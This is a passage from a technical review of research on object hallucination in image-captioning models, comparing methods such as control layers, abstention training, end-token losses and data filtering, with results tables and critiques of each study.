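It is less clear what determines where the models put the brackets. They may bracket an object when the image gives only weak evidence for it. They could also have learned which words tend to appear in brackets, such as "cup" or "book", and bracket those words whatever the image shows. One could test this by checking whether the same model brackets a tiny cup in one photograph but not a large one in another.

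### A dial for guessing

HallE-Control, the main method in the same paper, lets the user choose how much the model should guess. The researchers froze LLaVA and added one linear layer W just before the step that picks the next word. If e is the vector that the model would normally use for this step, the new layer changes it to

e′ = e + ε · W · e

where ε is a control value. During training, they set ε to −1 for 10,000 new captions that GPT-4 had written using only grounded objects, and to +1 for the 23,000 original descriptions, which include the omitted ones. In use, ε can take any value in between. The 13-billion-parameter version kept the brackets in its training captions, but the smaller one did not.

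| Model | ε | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Coverage | Objects per caption | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | no control layer | 82% | 25.3% | 33.6% | 9.3 | 110 |
| 7B | +1 | 89% | 26.6% | 32.8% | 9.7 | 109 |
| 7B | +0.5 | 85% | 27.9% | 34.0% | 8.8 | 109 |
| 7B | −0.5 | 81% | 24.9% | 35.9% | 8.0 | 118 |
| 7B | −1 | 76% | 20.9% | 33.9% | 8.0 | 134 |
| 13B | no control layer | 64% | 16.0% | 33.4% | 8.9 | 109 |
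| 13B | +1 | 65% | 14.6% | 36.1% | 8.4 | 102 |
| 13B | +0.5 | 65% | 14.4% | 32.3% | 8.5 | 104 |
| 13B | −0.5 | 66% | 13.8% | 33.1% | 8.4 | 106 |
| 13B | −1 | 43% | 6.4% | 34.4% | 8.8 | 136 |

Some of the larger model's mistakes at −1 probably went uncounted, which would make its result look better than it is. The paper's scoring instructions tell GPT-4 to ignore objects in brackets, and this model still used brackets at that setting. The 7-billion-parameter results are easier to interpret. Moving from +1 to −1 reduced the number of absent objects mentioned per caption from about 2.6 to 1.7, while coverage stayed about the same.

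Unlike KnowAda, the control layer made captions longer as they became more accurate, so a lower word count cannot explain the improvement, but the captions did name fewer objects. The test covered only 100 images and had no random control. GPT-4 wrote new captions for the −1 setting, so they differed from the original descriptions in style as well as in which objects they left out. A fair comparison would use GPT-4 captions written from randomly shortened object lists.

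The dial does not work smoothly in the larger model, whose scores hardly change between +1 and −0.5 and improve only at −1. At +1, the model's descriptions can also go badly wrong. In one printed example, its description of a kitchen includes dozens of bracketed items, many repeated, including bananas, broccoli, wine glasses and potted herbs.

The experiment's new layer lowered the error rate even though it comes after all the image processing and cannot improve the model's perception. So the frozen model could already have described these images more accurately, and training on the original captions had not destroyed that ability. But the layer may have lowered the error rate simply by making the model less likely to use certain risky words.

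### Teaching a model to answer "I don't know"

Another option is to train a model to answer that it cannot tell. In *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*, Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024) searched VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with several human answers each. They found 13,807 training questions with at least one answer such as "don't know" or "not sure", and had OpenAI language models turn the human answers into sentences that express doubt. For example, when annotators disagreed about the word on a ramp, the new answer was that it is hard to be sure, with a list of three possible readings.

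After training with these answers, LLaVA-1.5 expressed doubt on 83.67% of the test questions of this kind, up from 3.73% and compared with 41.97% for GPT-4V. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 75% to 69.5% on ordinary VQAv2 questions but rose from 68.8% to 73.6% on OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge. On POPE's random objects, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.1% as the model answered yes less often.

The 83.67% measures only how often the model expresses doubt when it should. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how often it does so when the answer is plain. An answer passes if it contains a phrase such as "not sure", so a model that always began with those words would score 100%. The ordinary questions only partly address this, since an answer to them counts as correct if it contains the right word anywhere. "I'm not sure, but it may be a cup" could pass both tests.

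A bigger problem for the argument about unseen details is that the training answers reflect people's doubt, not the model's. Everyone who looks at the full-size monorail photograph can read "SAHARA", so no annotator would answer "don't know". Training on such answers teaches a model to say "don't know" where people would, which helps only if the model and people find the same things hard to see. The text experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest why this matters, since "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions did not teach the model when to abstain.

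In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) based the labels on the student's own answers instead. They put each question to LLaVA-1.5 ten times and counted it as known if at least 70% of the answers were right. For unknown questions, the preferred training answer was a refusal. The next table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, as percentages of all 3,000 test questions, 40% of which were unknown. CPO and ORPO are similar to DPO but do not need a frozen copy of the model.

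| Training | Correct answers | Refusals of unknown questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 |
| imitation | 34.4 | 32.7 | 67.1 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 58.3 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 |

After imitation training, the model refused most of the unknown questions but lost a quarter of its correct answers. With ORPO, it lost none but refused only about a third of the unknown questions. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The paper's headline improvement, from 57.9% to 67.3%, comes from CPO in a separate test with solved examples in the prompt.

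These questions test knowledge rather than perception. Song and colleagues removed unclear images and questions that only required reading text or simple perception, so the model typically fails because it lacks some fact about a clearly visible object. They report that the training also carried over to blurred photographs, which suggests that a model can apply the same kind of caution to what it sees poorly.

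But a refusal does not prove that the model has noticed what is missing. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models, from the InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL families, questions that no one could answer from the image. Asking the models to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. A vaguer instruction, to refuse whatever "should not be answered", did not mention evidence but still raised them by 18 to 41 points. In the smallest model, the vague instruction had the larger effect. Moving the same instruction from before the question to after it changed the refusal rate on the same images by up to 15 points.

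Fine-tuning increased refusals further, but some responses combined a refusal with an attempted answer. Suresh and colleagues therefore recommend separating a model's recognition of missing evidence from its general tendency to refuse. For the same reason, a test of "I don't know" training should pair each image with a sharper or closer version. A model that has learned to judge what it can see should stop refusing once the detail is legible.

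A description would need to admit which details the student can't make out and still describe the rest, since refusing to describe a whole street because of one illegible sign would be useless. KnowAda's questions could identify those details. If the student can't read the name of a hotel, the rewritten caption could mention "a sign too small to read" instead of dropping the name. The student would then learn a caption that is true of the input it receives, provided the questions can show whether it read the name or guessed it.

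## Tests of what trained models see and when they stop

A model that has described everything it can make out could avoid guessing by ending the description there. Models learn when to stop from their training captions, by learning to predict the end-of-text token like any other token. When a caption continues past the last thing the model can see, training lowers the probability of stopping at that point. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argue in *Less is More* that over-detailed captions cause hallucination in this way. Other researchers have tested whether trained models can recognise that the objects they invent are absent.

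### What makes a description end

Yue and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA during three passes over LLaVA-Instruct. In the second half of training, the model became less likely to stop where the reference descriptions stop. They attribute this to excessive detail in the descriptions, but they did not train a comparison model on plainer ones. Imitation alone is also unlikely to explain the change, since a model that fits its training descriptions better should get better at predicting where they end.

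To find out what the end token depends on, they gave the finished LLaVA-1.5-7B 500 of LLaVA-Instruct's detailed descriptions with their images, and recorded the probability of stopping after each sentence. It rose towards the end of the description, which could simply mean that the model had learned the usual length. They therefore changed what the model received while keeping every sentence in the same position:

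- Adding noise to the image raised the probability of stopping.
- Placing an unrelated second image beside the first lowered it, and so did replacing the first image with an unrelated one.
- Hiding the first 30 tokens of the description lowered it.

Yue and colleagues also estimated how strongly each part of the input affected the next token, by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. For ordinary words, the current sentence mattered about as much as all the earlier ones together, but for the end token the earlier sentences mattered much more. They conclude that the model compares what it has written with what it sees, and could therefore stop once it has described what it can perceive.

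The probes support the first conclusion better than the second. Crowded pictures probably have longer captions in the training set, and the model may process a noisy photograph as if it were a plain scene. A model that had learned only to write longer captions for pictures that look more crowded would pass all three tests without any estimate of what it can't perceive. In the laptop example, it would still name the small object, as every training caption does, even though it can't see what the object is.

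### A loss that never discourages stopping

In ordinary training, the end token competes with every other token at every position, so raising the probability of the caption's next word takes probability away from stopping. Yue and colleagues changed the softmax, the formula that turns the model's scores z into probabilities. Wherever the caption continues, they leave out the end token:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v), summed over all tokens v except the end token

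The method keeps the ordinary formula where the caption ends. Training then raises the end token's score at real endings and never directly lowers it elsewhere.

Suppose 10% of training captions with the same image vectors and the same preceding text end after a given sentence. Let e be this share and p the model's probability of stopping there. The slope of the ordinary loss with respect to the end token's score is p − e, so training settles at p = e, or 10%. With the changed loss, the slope is −e(1 − p), which is negative for any p below 1, so the best fit is to stop every time. A simple average of the two losses has its minimum at p = 2e/(1 + e), or about 18%.

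In practice, a single pass over the data does not get that far, and Yue and colleagues found that the tendency to stop rose and then levelled off. But the loss does not depend on whether the next detail is visible, so it encourages earlier stopping in general. Any match between where the model stops and what it can perceive has to come from how the model already processes the image.

They trained four existing models further with this loss and had each describe 500 COCO images. CHAIR-S here counts captions, not sentences.

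| Model | Further training data | Words | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | all of LLaVA-Instruct | 100.6 → 76.2 | 50.0% → 36.8% | 15.4% → 11.3% | 77.1% → 74.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | its detailed descriptions | 100.6 → 79.7 | 50.0% → 40.2% | 15.4% → 12.3% | 77.1% → 75.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | its detailed descriptions | 100.9 → 85.1 | 47.2% → 36.8% | 13.0% → 11.4% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
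| LLaVA 7B | its detailed descriptions | 57.8 → 39.9 | 35.4% → 27.0% | 13.8% → 13.2% | 64.8% → 57.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | its detailed descriptions | 87.2 → 62.2 | 38.0% → 27.0% | 11.1% → 9.8% | 66.3% → 66.6% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B generated a quarter less text and lost only 2.8 points of coverage, a much better trade-off than most in KnowAda's human ratings. The original LLaVA did worse, because its coverage fell by almost eight points while its error rate per object barely changed, so its descriptions mostly just contained less. Further training with the ordinary loss left LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rates fluctuating around their starting level, which shows that the improvement came from changing the loss. FaithScore, which uses other models instead of COCO's labels to check each statement against the image, rose only from 87.0 to 88.4.

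### Cutting the ends off captions

Since later parts of a description contain more errors, any method that shortens descriptions will improve CHAIR scores. Yue and colleagues therefore compared their models with two cruder ways of shortening descriptions. One cuts every caption off after a set proportion of its length, which they varied, and the other adjusts the end token's score while the original model generates text. Both reduced hallucination, but they either reduced it less than the new loss did or lost more coverage. The paper gives these results only as curves from single runs.

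Truncation removes the same proportion of every caption, so if the retrained model does better at equal coverage, its stopping points probably depend partly on the image. The omitted objects also suggest this. The model retrained on all of LLaVA-Instruct left out 263 invented objects and 104 correct ones that were in the original captions. Invented objects were therefore 72% of the omissions, but only about 27% of all objects in the original captions (0.90 invented and 2.45 correct per caption). Part of this difference is due to position, because objects near the end of a caption are more often wrong.

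The retrained model stops early and also changes what it mentions. In one printed example, the original description of a man at a laptop goes on to list a mouse, a cell phone and a clock on the wall. The new one leaves these out but adds shelves behind him and a remark about the sizes of the books. A fairer truncation test would cut each original caption to the length of the retrained model's caption for the same image. If the two then had similar error rates, the benefit would come from choosing the right length for each image. Any remaining difference would come from choosing better things to mention.

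### Removing examples that discourage stopping

The paper's second remedy changes the training data and keeps the ordinary loss. An already trained LLaVA-1.5-7B reads each example in LLaVA-Instruct, and two sums measure how the example would affect stopping:

S_neg = −Σ log(1 − p_end), over all positions where the text continues

S_pos = −Σ log p_end, over all positions where it ends

S_neg is large if the text continues where the model would have stopped. S_pos is large if the text ends where the model would have continued, because such an example teaches the model to stop. The filter removes the examples with the highest S_neg − S_pos.

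For instance, suppose a description continues past two points where the model assigned a 60% probability to stopping at each, then ends where the model assigned it 90%. If we ignore all other positions, S_neg is 1.83, S_pos is 0.11 and the score is 1.72, which makes the description a candidate for removal. If it instead continued past one such point and ended where the model assigned stopping only 10%, the score would be 0.92 − 2.30 = −1.39, so the description would be kept.

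Yue and colleagues then trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA from the start of instruction tuning on what was left.

| Examples removed | Words in the model's captions | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.8 | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| highest-scoring 10% | 63.7 | 35.4% | 14.0% | 64.5% |
| highest-scoring 20% | 45.5 | 27.0% | 10.6% | 58.9% |
| highest-scoring 30% | 49.2 | 29.4% | 11.7% | 58.0% |
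| random 20% | 68.9 | 35.5% | 11.8% | 61.9% |
| lowest-scoring 20% | 100.6 | 46.6% | 18.9% | 68.6% |

Removing a random fifth lengthened the captions by 11 words and lowered CHAIR-I by two points, which gives some idea of how much single runs vary. The best filter beat random removal by only 1.2 points on CHAIR-I, so its advantage in accuracy per object could be chance. Its advantage on CHAIR-S was 8.5 points, but its captions were also a third shorter.

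The last row is harder to dismiss. When the examples that most encourage stopping were removed, the model wrote captions 74% longer than it did after training on the full set, and more of the objects in them were wrong. Yet removing those examples barely changed the average length of the training texts, from 178.3 to 176.8. Removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered it to 168.2. A minority of examples can therefore strongly affect how much a model writes, and the average length of the training texts is a poor guide to that effect.

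This is good evidence that training data affects hallucination by changing when models stop writing. It is weaker evidence about the effect of unseen details, because the filter doesn't check what the extra sentences describe. An example scores high if its text continues past a likely stopping point, whether the next sentence is about a distant sign or a large red bus. The result is consistent with KnowAda's control, in which deleting random details worked nearly as well as deleting unknown ones.

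Neither the new loss nor the filtered data improved answers to yes-or-no questions. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 was 85.9 before further training, 86.1 after training with the ordinary loss and 86.0 after training with the new one. The original LLaVA's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 59.7% with filtered data. LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions therefore changed without any measurable change in its ability to recognise a named object.

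### Asking the model about its own inventions

A model that invents an object because it cannot see that part of the image should do no better when asked about the object directly. In their work on OSCAR, Chen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 COCO images. For each absent object it mentioned, they asked the same model whether the object was in the image and deleted it from the caption if the answer was no. CHAIR-S fell from 49.0% to 36.0% and CHAIR-I from 14.3% to 9.3%.

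Of every 100 objects the model mentioned, 14.3 were not in the image. Removing 5.5 of these leaves 8.8 absent objects out of 94.5, or 9.3%, so the model rejected about 39% of the absent objects it had mentioned. In one example, it describes a clock on the wall, then correctly answers that there is no clock.

For these objects, the model had enough information to avoid the mistake, so poor perception does not fully explain it. But the model could answer "no" without seeing that the wall is empty. If the laptop example had five equally common objects, each would have a probability of 20%. A description that continues would have to name one of them, but the best answer to "Is there a cup?" would be no, because a cup is probably not there. Asking the same questions with that part of the image hidden would show how many of the rejections depend on seeing it.

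Chen and colleagues asked only about invented objects, so their test does not measure how many real ones the model would have rejected. As a rough guide, Yue and colleagues' POPE results imply that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly rejects about 21% of present objects and correctly rejects about 95% of absent ones. The 39% in Chen and colleagues' test is far below that 95%, so the absent objects that a model mentions unprompted seem to be far harder for it to reject than those chosen for a benchmark.

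Some of the remaining inventions may be accurate descriptions wrongly counted as hallucinations. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO images and checked by hand everything that CHAIR counted as a hallucination. CHAIR was wrong in more than 55% of cases. COCO's annotations often omit small or background objects, such as a laptop's keyboard, a traffic light or the table under other objects. CHAIR also makes errors in processing captions. It counts an orange when the caption mentions "orange juice", a passenger when it mentions passenger seating, and a car when it states that there are no cars.

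If that share applies to Chen and colleagues' test, at most 45% of the objects counted as invented were actually invented. The model rejected 39% of all the counted objects, so it may have caught most of its true mistakes. It caught fewer if many of the objects it rejected were really in the images and COCO's annotators had missed them. Human labels for the accepted and rejected objects would show which happened and how much of LLaVA-1.5's hallucination a simple second question can't catch.

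### Two studies that find perception good enough

Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, tested CLIP, the encoder LLaVA uses, without a language model attached. Their test set, OHD-Caps, pairs each image with one accurate caption and others that contain hallucinated objects. The usual way to choose among captions is CLIPScore, which measures how closely CLIP's vector for the whole caption matches its vector for the image. Oh and Hwang added a separate score for each noun and took the average:

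F-CLIPScore = [score(caption) + score(noun 1) + … + score(noun N)] / (N + 1)

Without any training, this raised the original CLIP's share of correct choices from 22.6% to 62.2% on COCO images and from 12.4% to 46.6% on nocaps images. The image vectors were the same in both cases, so they must have contained information about the objects that the ordinary score did not use. Oh and Hwang infer that the encoder's capacity may not be the main cause of object hallucination.

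The inference is reasonable for objects prominent enough to be named in a short caption. But the method chose wrongly for 38% of the COCO images, whereas a CLIP fine-tuned for this test chose wrongly for only 16%. That fine-tuning changed both the image and the text encoder, so the gap doesn't show how much information the original image vectors lacked. The test also doesn't cover the details at issue with dense captions, such as the number of limousines under a track or the name on a hotel.

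Oh and Hwang also used their score to filter the image-caption pairs for LLaVA's first training stage. Dropping the worst-matching 30% raised POPE accuracy from 50.6% to 55.5%, but dropping 20%, 40%, 50% or 60% gave between 50.1% and 51.8%. Guessing gives about 50%, so this is very weak evidence that the filter works. They lacked the computing resources for instruction tuning, the next stage.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, make the broader case that newer models mostly hallucinate for reasons other than poor sight. Their benchmark, HalluScope, has two sets of about 3,000 COCO images, one built from COCO's own object labels and one from the labels of an object detector. They ask four questions about each image. For a photograph of a baseball game, these are:

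1. Does it contain a baseball bat? (It does.)
2. Does it contain a statue? (It does not, and a statue would be out of place.)
3. Does it contain a baseball cap? (It does not, but one would fit the scene.)
4. What logo is on the batter's baseball cap? (The model should point out that there is no cap.)

They find the plausible absent object by adding up how strongly each candidate is associated with the objects in the image. The association between two objects a and b is log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))], which is positive if the two appear together more often than they would by chance. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the set built from COCO's labels.

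| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |

Khayatan and colleagues use the first two columns to measure how well the models see. They report that accuracy on both is always above 85%, but Molmo scored 76.5% on unrelated objects in the detector-based set. They attribute the drop in the third column to learned associations between objects, and the further drop in the fourth to the wording of the question.

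The first two columns don't measure perception well, though. The present object is the one most strongly associated with the plausible absent object, so it also fits the scene. A model that recognised only "baseball game" could answer yes for the bat and no for the statue without detecting either. A better measure is how much more often a model answers yes for a plausible object when it is present than when it is absent. The difference is 49 points for LLaVA-1.5 (94.8% against 45.4%), 64 for InternVL3.5 and 79 for Qwen2-VL. Perception may explain part of this variation between models. Qwen2-VL's lead is uncertain because Khayatan and colleagues used the same model to check doubtful labels.

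Their own training method provides better evidence that sight is not the only limit. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 20,000 pairs of better and worse answers, adjusting only the language model. Averaged over both sets of images, correct answers about plausible absent objects rose from 58.5% to 76.5%, and those about present objects fell from 94.9% to 87.4%. Part of this is a general shift towards "no", but the gap between the rates of yes answers for present and absent objects still widened from 53 to 64 points. Because the encoder had not changed, its vectors must have held information that the language model had not been using. The training also reduced the share of true premises the model accepted on another benchmark from 100% to 76%, and lowered its MM-Vet score from 38 to 34.5.

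### Recognising a named object and finding it unprompted

Both studies name the object and ask the model or encoder to judge it, whereas a captioning model has to find the objects itself. Judging a named object is easier, just as a cat hidden in a picture is easier to spot once somebody mentions it. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point formally with a theorem relating errors in generation to errors in judging. The clock that LLaVA-1.5 first described and then denied is an example of this gap. High accuracy on named objects therefore does not show that a model could write a correct description without help, and its free descriptions may still contain many errors.

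The studies also rely on objects that software or annotators could identify with some confidence, so they leave out many of the small, distant and illegible things covered by the argument about unseen details.

Even if learned associations cause these mistakes, the training captions could still be responsible. A wrong "yes" about the baseball cap could be the kind of guess that the narrow claim predicts. The mistake fits that claim if the batter's head is a few pixels wide, but it fits the broad claim if his bare head fills a quarter of the frame. Khayatan and colleagues do not sort their results by size. They also compare five models that differ in encoder, resolution and training data together, so their results can't show where the associations came from.

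LLaVA-1.5's 6.3% on questions with false premises probably reflects the shortage of such questions in early instruction sets more than the detail in its captions.

### Length or content

Long descriptions contain more errors towards the end, but this doesn't show that length causes them. Feng and colleagues measured the objects that several models mention in descriptions of 500 images and found that the objects' average size falls steadily as the text goes on. Models start with the main subject and move on to the background, so objects mentioned late are likely to be small. Difficulty perceiving small objects would therefore produce more errors at the end even if length itself had no effect.

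A model's earlier text can mislead it too. In one example from Feng and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 wrote that there were five people in a scene. When they hid its first sentence, which included the word "several", the most likely number became four. Their remedy is to have the model write several short facts about the image independently and then merge them. They scored the results by using CLIP to compare parts of the caption with parts of the image. With the remedy, LLaVA-1.5 scored 25.8 for detail, against 25.5 without it, and 28.4 for accuracy, against 28.3. These differences are tiny, and CLIP itself may miss the details in question.

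Zheng, Qian and colleagues separated the effects of length and content more directly in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (ICCV 2025), testing LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat. In one test, they cropped each image to the central third of its area, which left fewer things to describe. In another, they put two sentences about the image into the prompt and asked for other details. Hallucinations appeared earlier in the response in both tests, and earlier still when they added more sentences to the prompt. Neither change should have had this effect if the number of words already written were the cause. They conclude that models start inventing things when they run out of things they can recognise but still need to complete the description.

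When the researchers gave each image five different prompts, about 70% of the hallucinated objects appeared in more than one response. We would expect this if the objects were guesses based on the scene, such as a mouse on a desk, because the scene is the same for every prompt. Random errors would not recur this often. Some of the repetition may also come from real objects that COCO's annotators missed.

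Their method can reduce hallucination without shortening captions. It prompts the model to hallucinate objects, for example by adding "There is also" to a finished description, uses the results to identify suspect objects, and makes those objects less likely to appear in the final caption. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S fell from 52.2% to 41.6%, while coverage (80.3% to 80.1%) and length (100.8 to 100.0 words) hardly changed. Yue and colleagues achieved a somewhat larger drop, but their captions became a quarter shorter.

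Neither study of length varied the training captions, so both bear only indirectly on the argument. Feng and colleagues' hand check means that, at least where CHAIR is the measure, some "hallucinations" by students trained on richer captions could be correct details missing from the annotations. This would exaggerate the harm from rich captions. Some of the fine-tuning comparisons that found harm reduced this problem by using independent annotations or human raters.

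Noise made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to produce the end token, yet cropping made its invented details appear sooner. Both results make sense if a model shortens its description when it sees less, but not by enough. Imitation could produce this habit, because teachers and annotators set the length of a caption by what they can see themselves. A student with poorer sight would then learn to keep writing after it has described everything it can make out. On this account, the risk in a training caption depends on how much of it describes things the student can't see, and word count is only a rough proxy. For example, a student might learn safely from a hundred words about a crowded market stall in the foreground, but have to invent half of a hundred words about a foggy beach.
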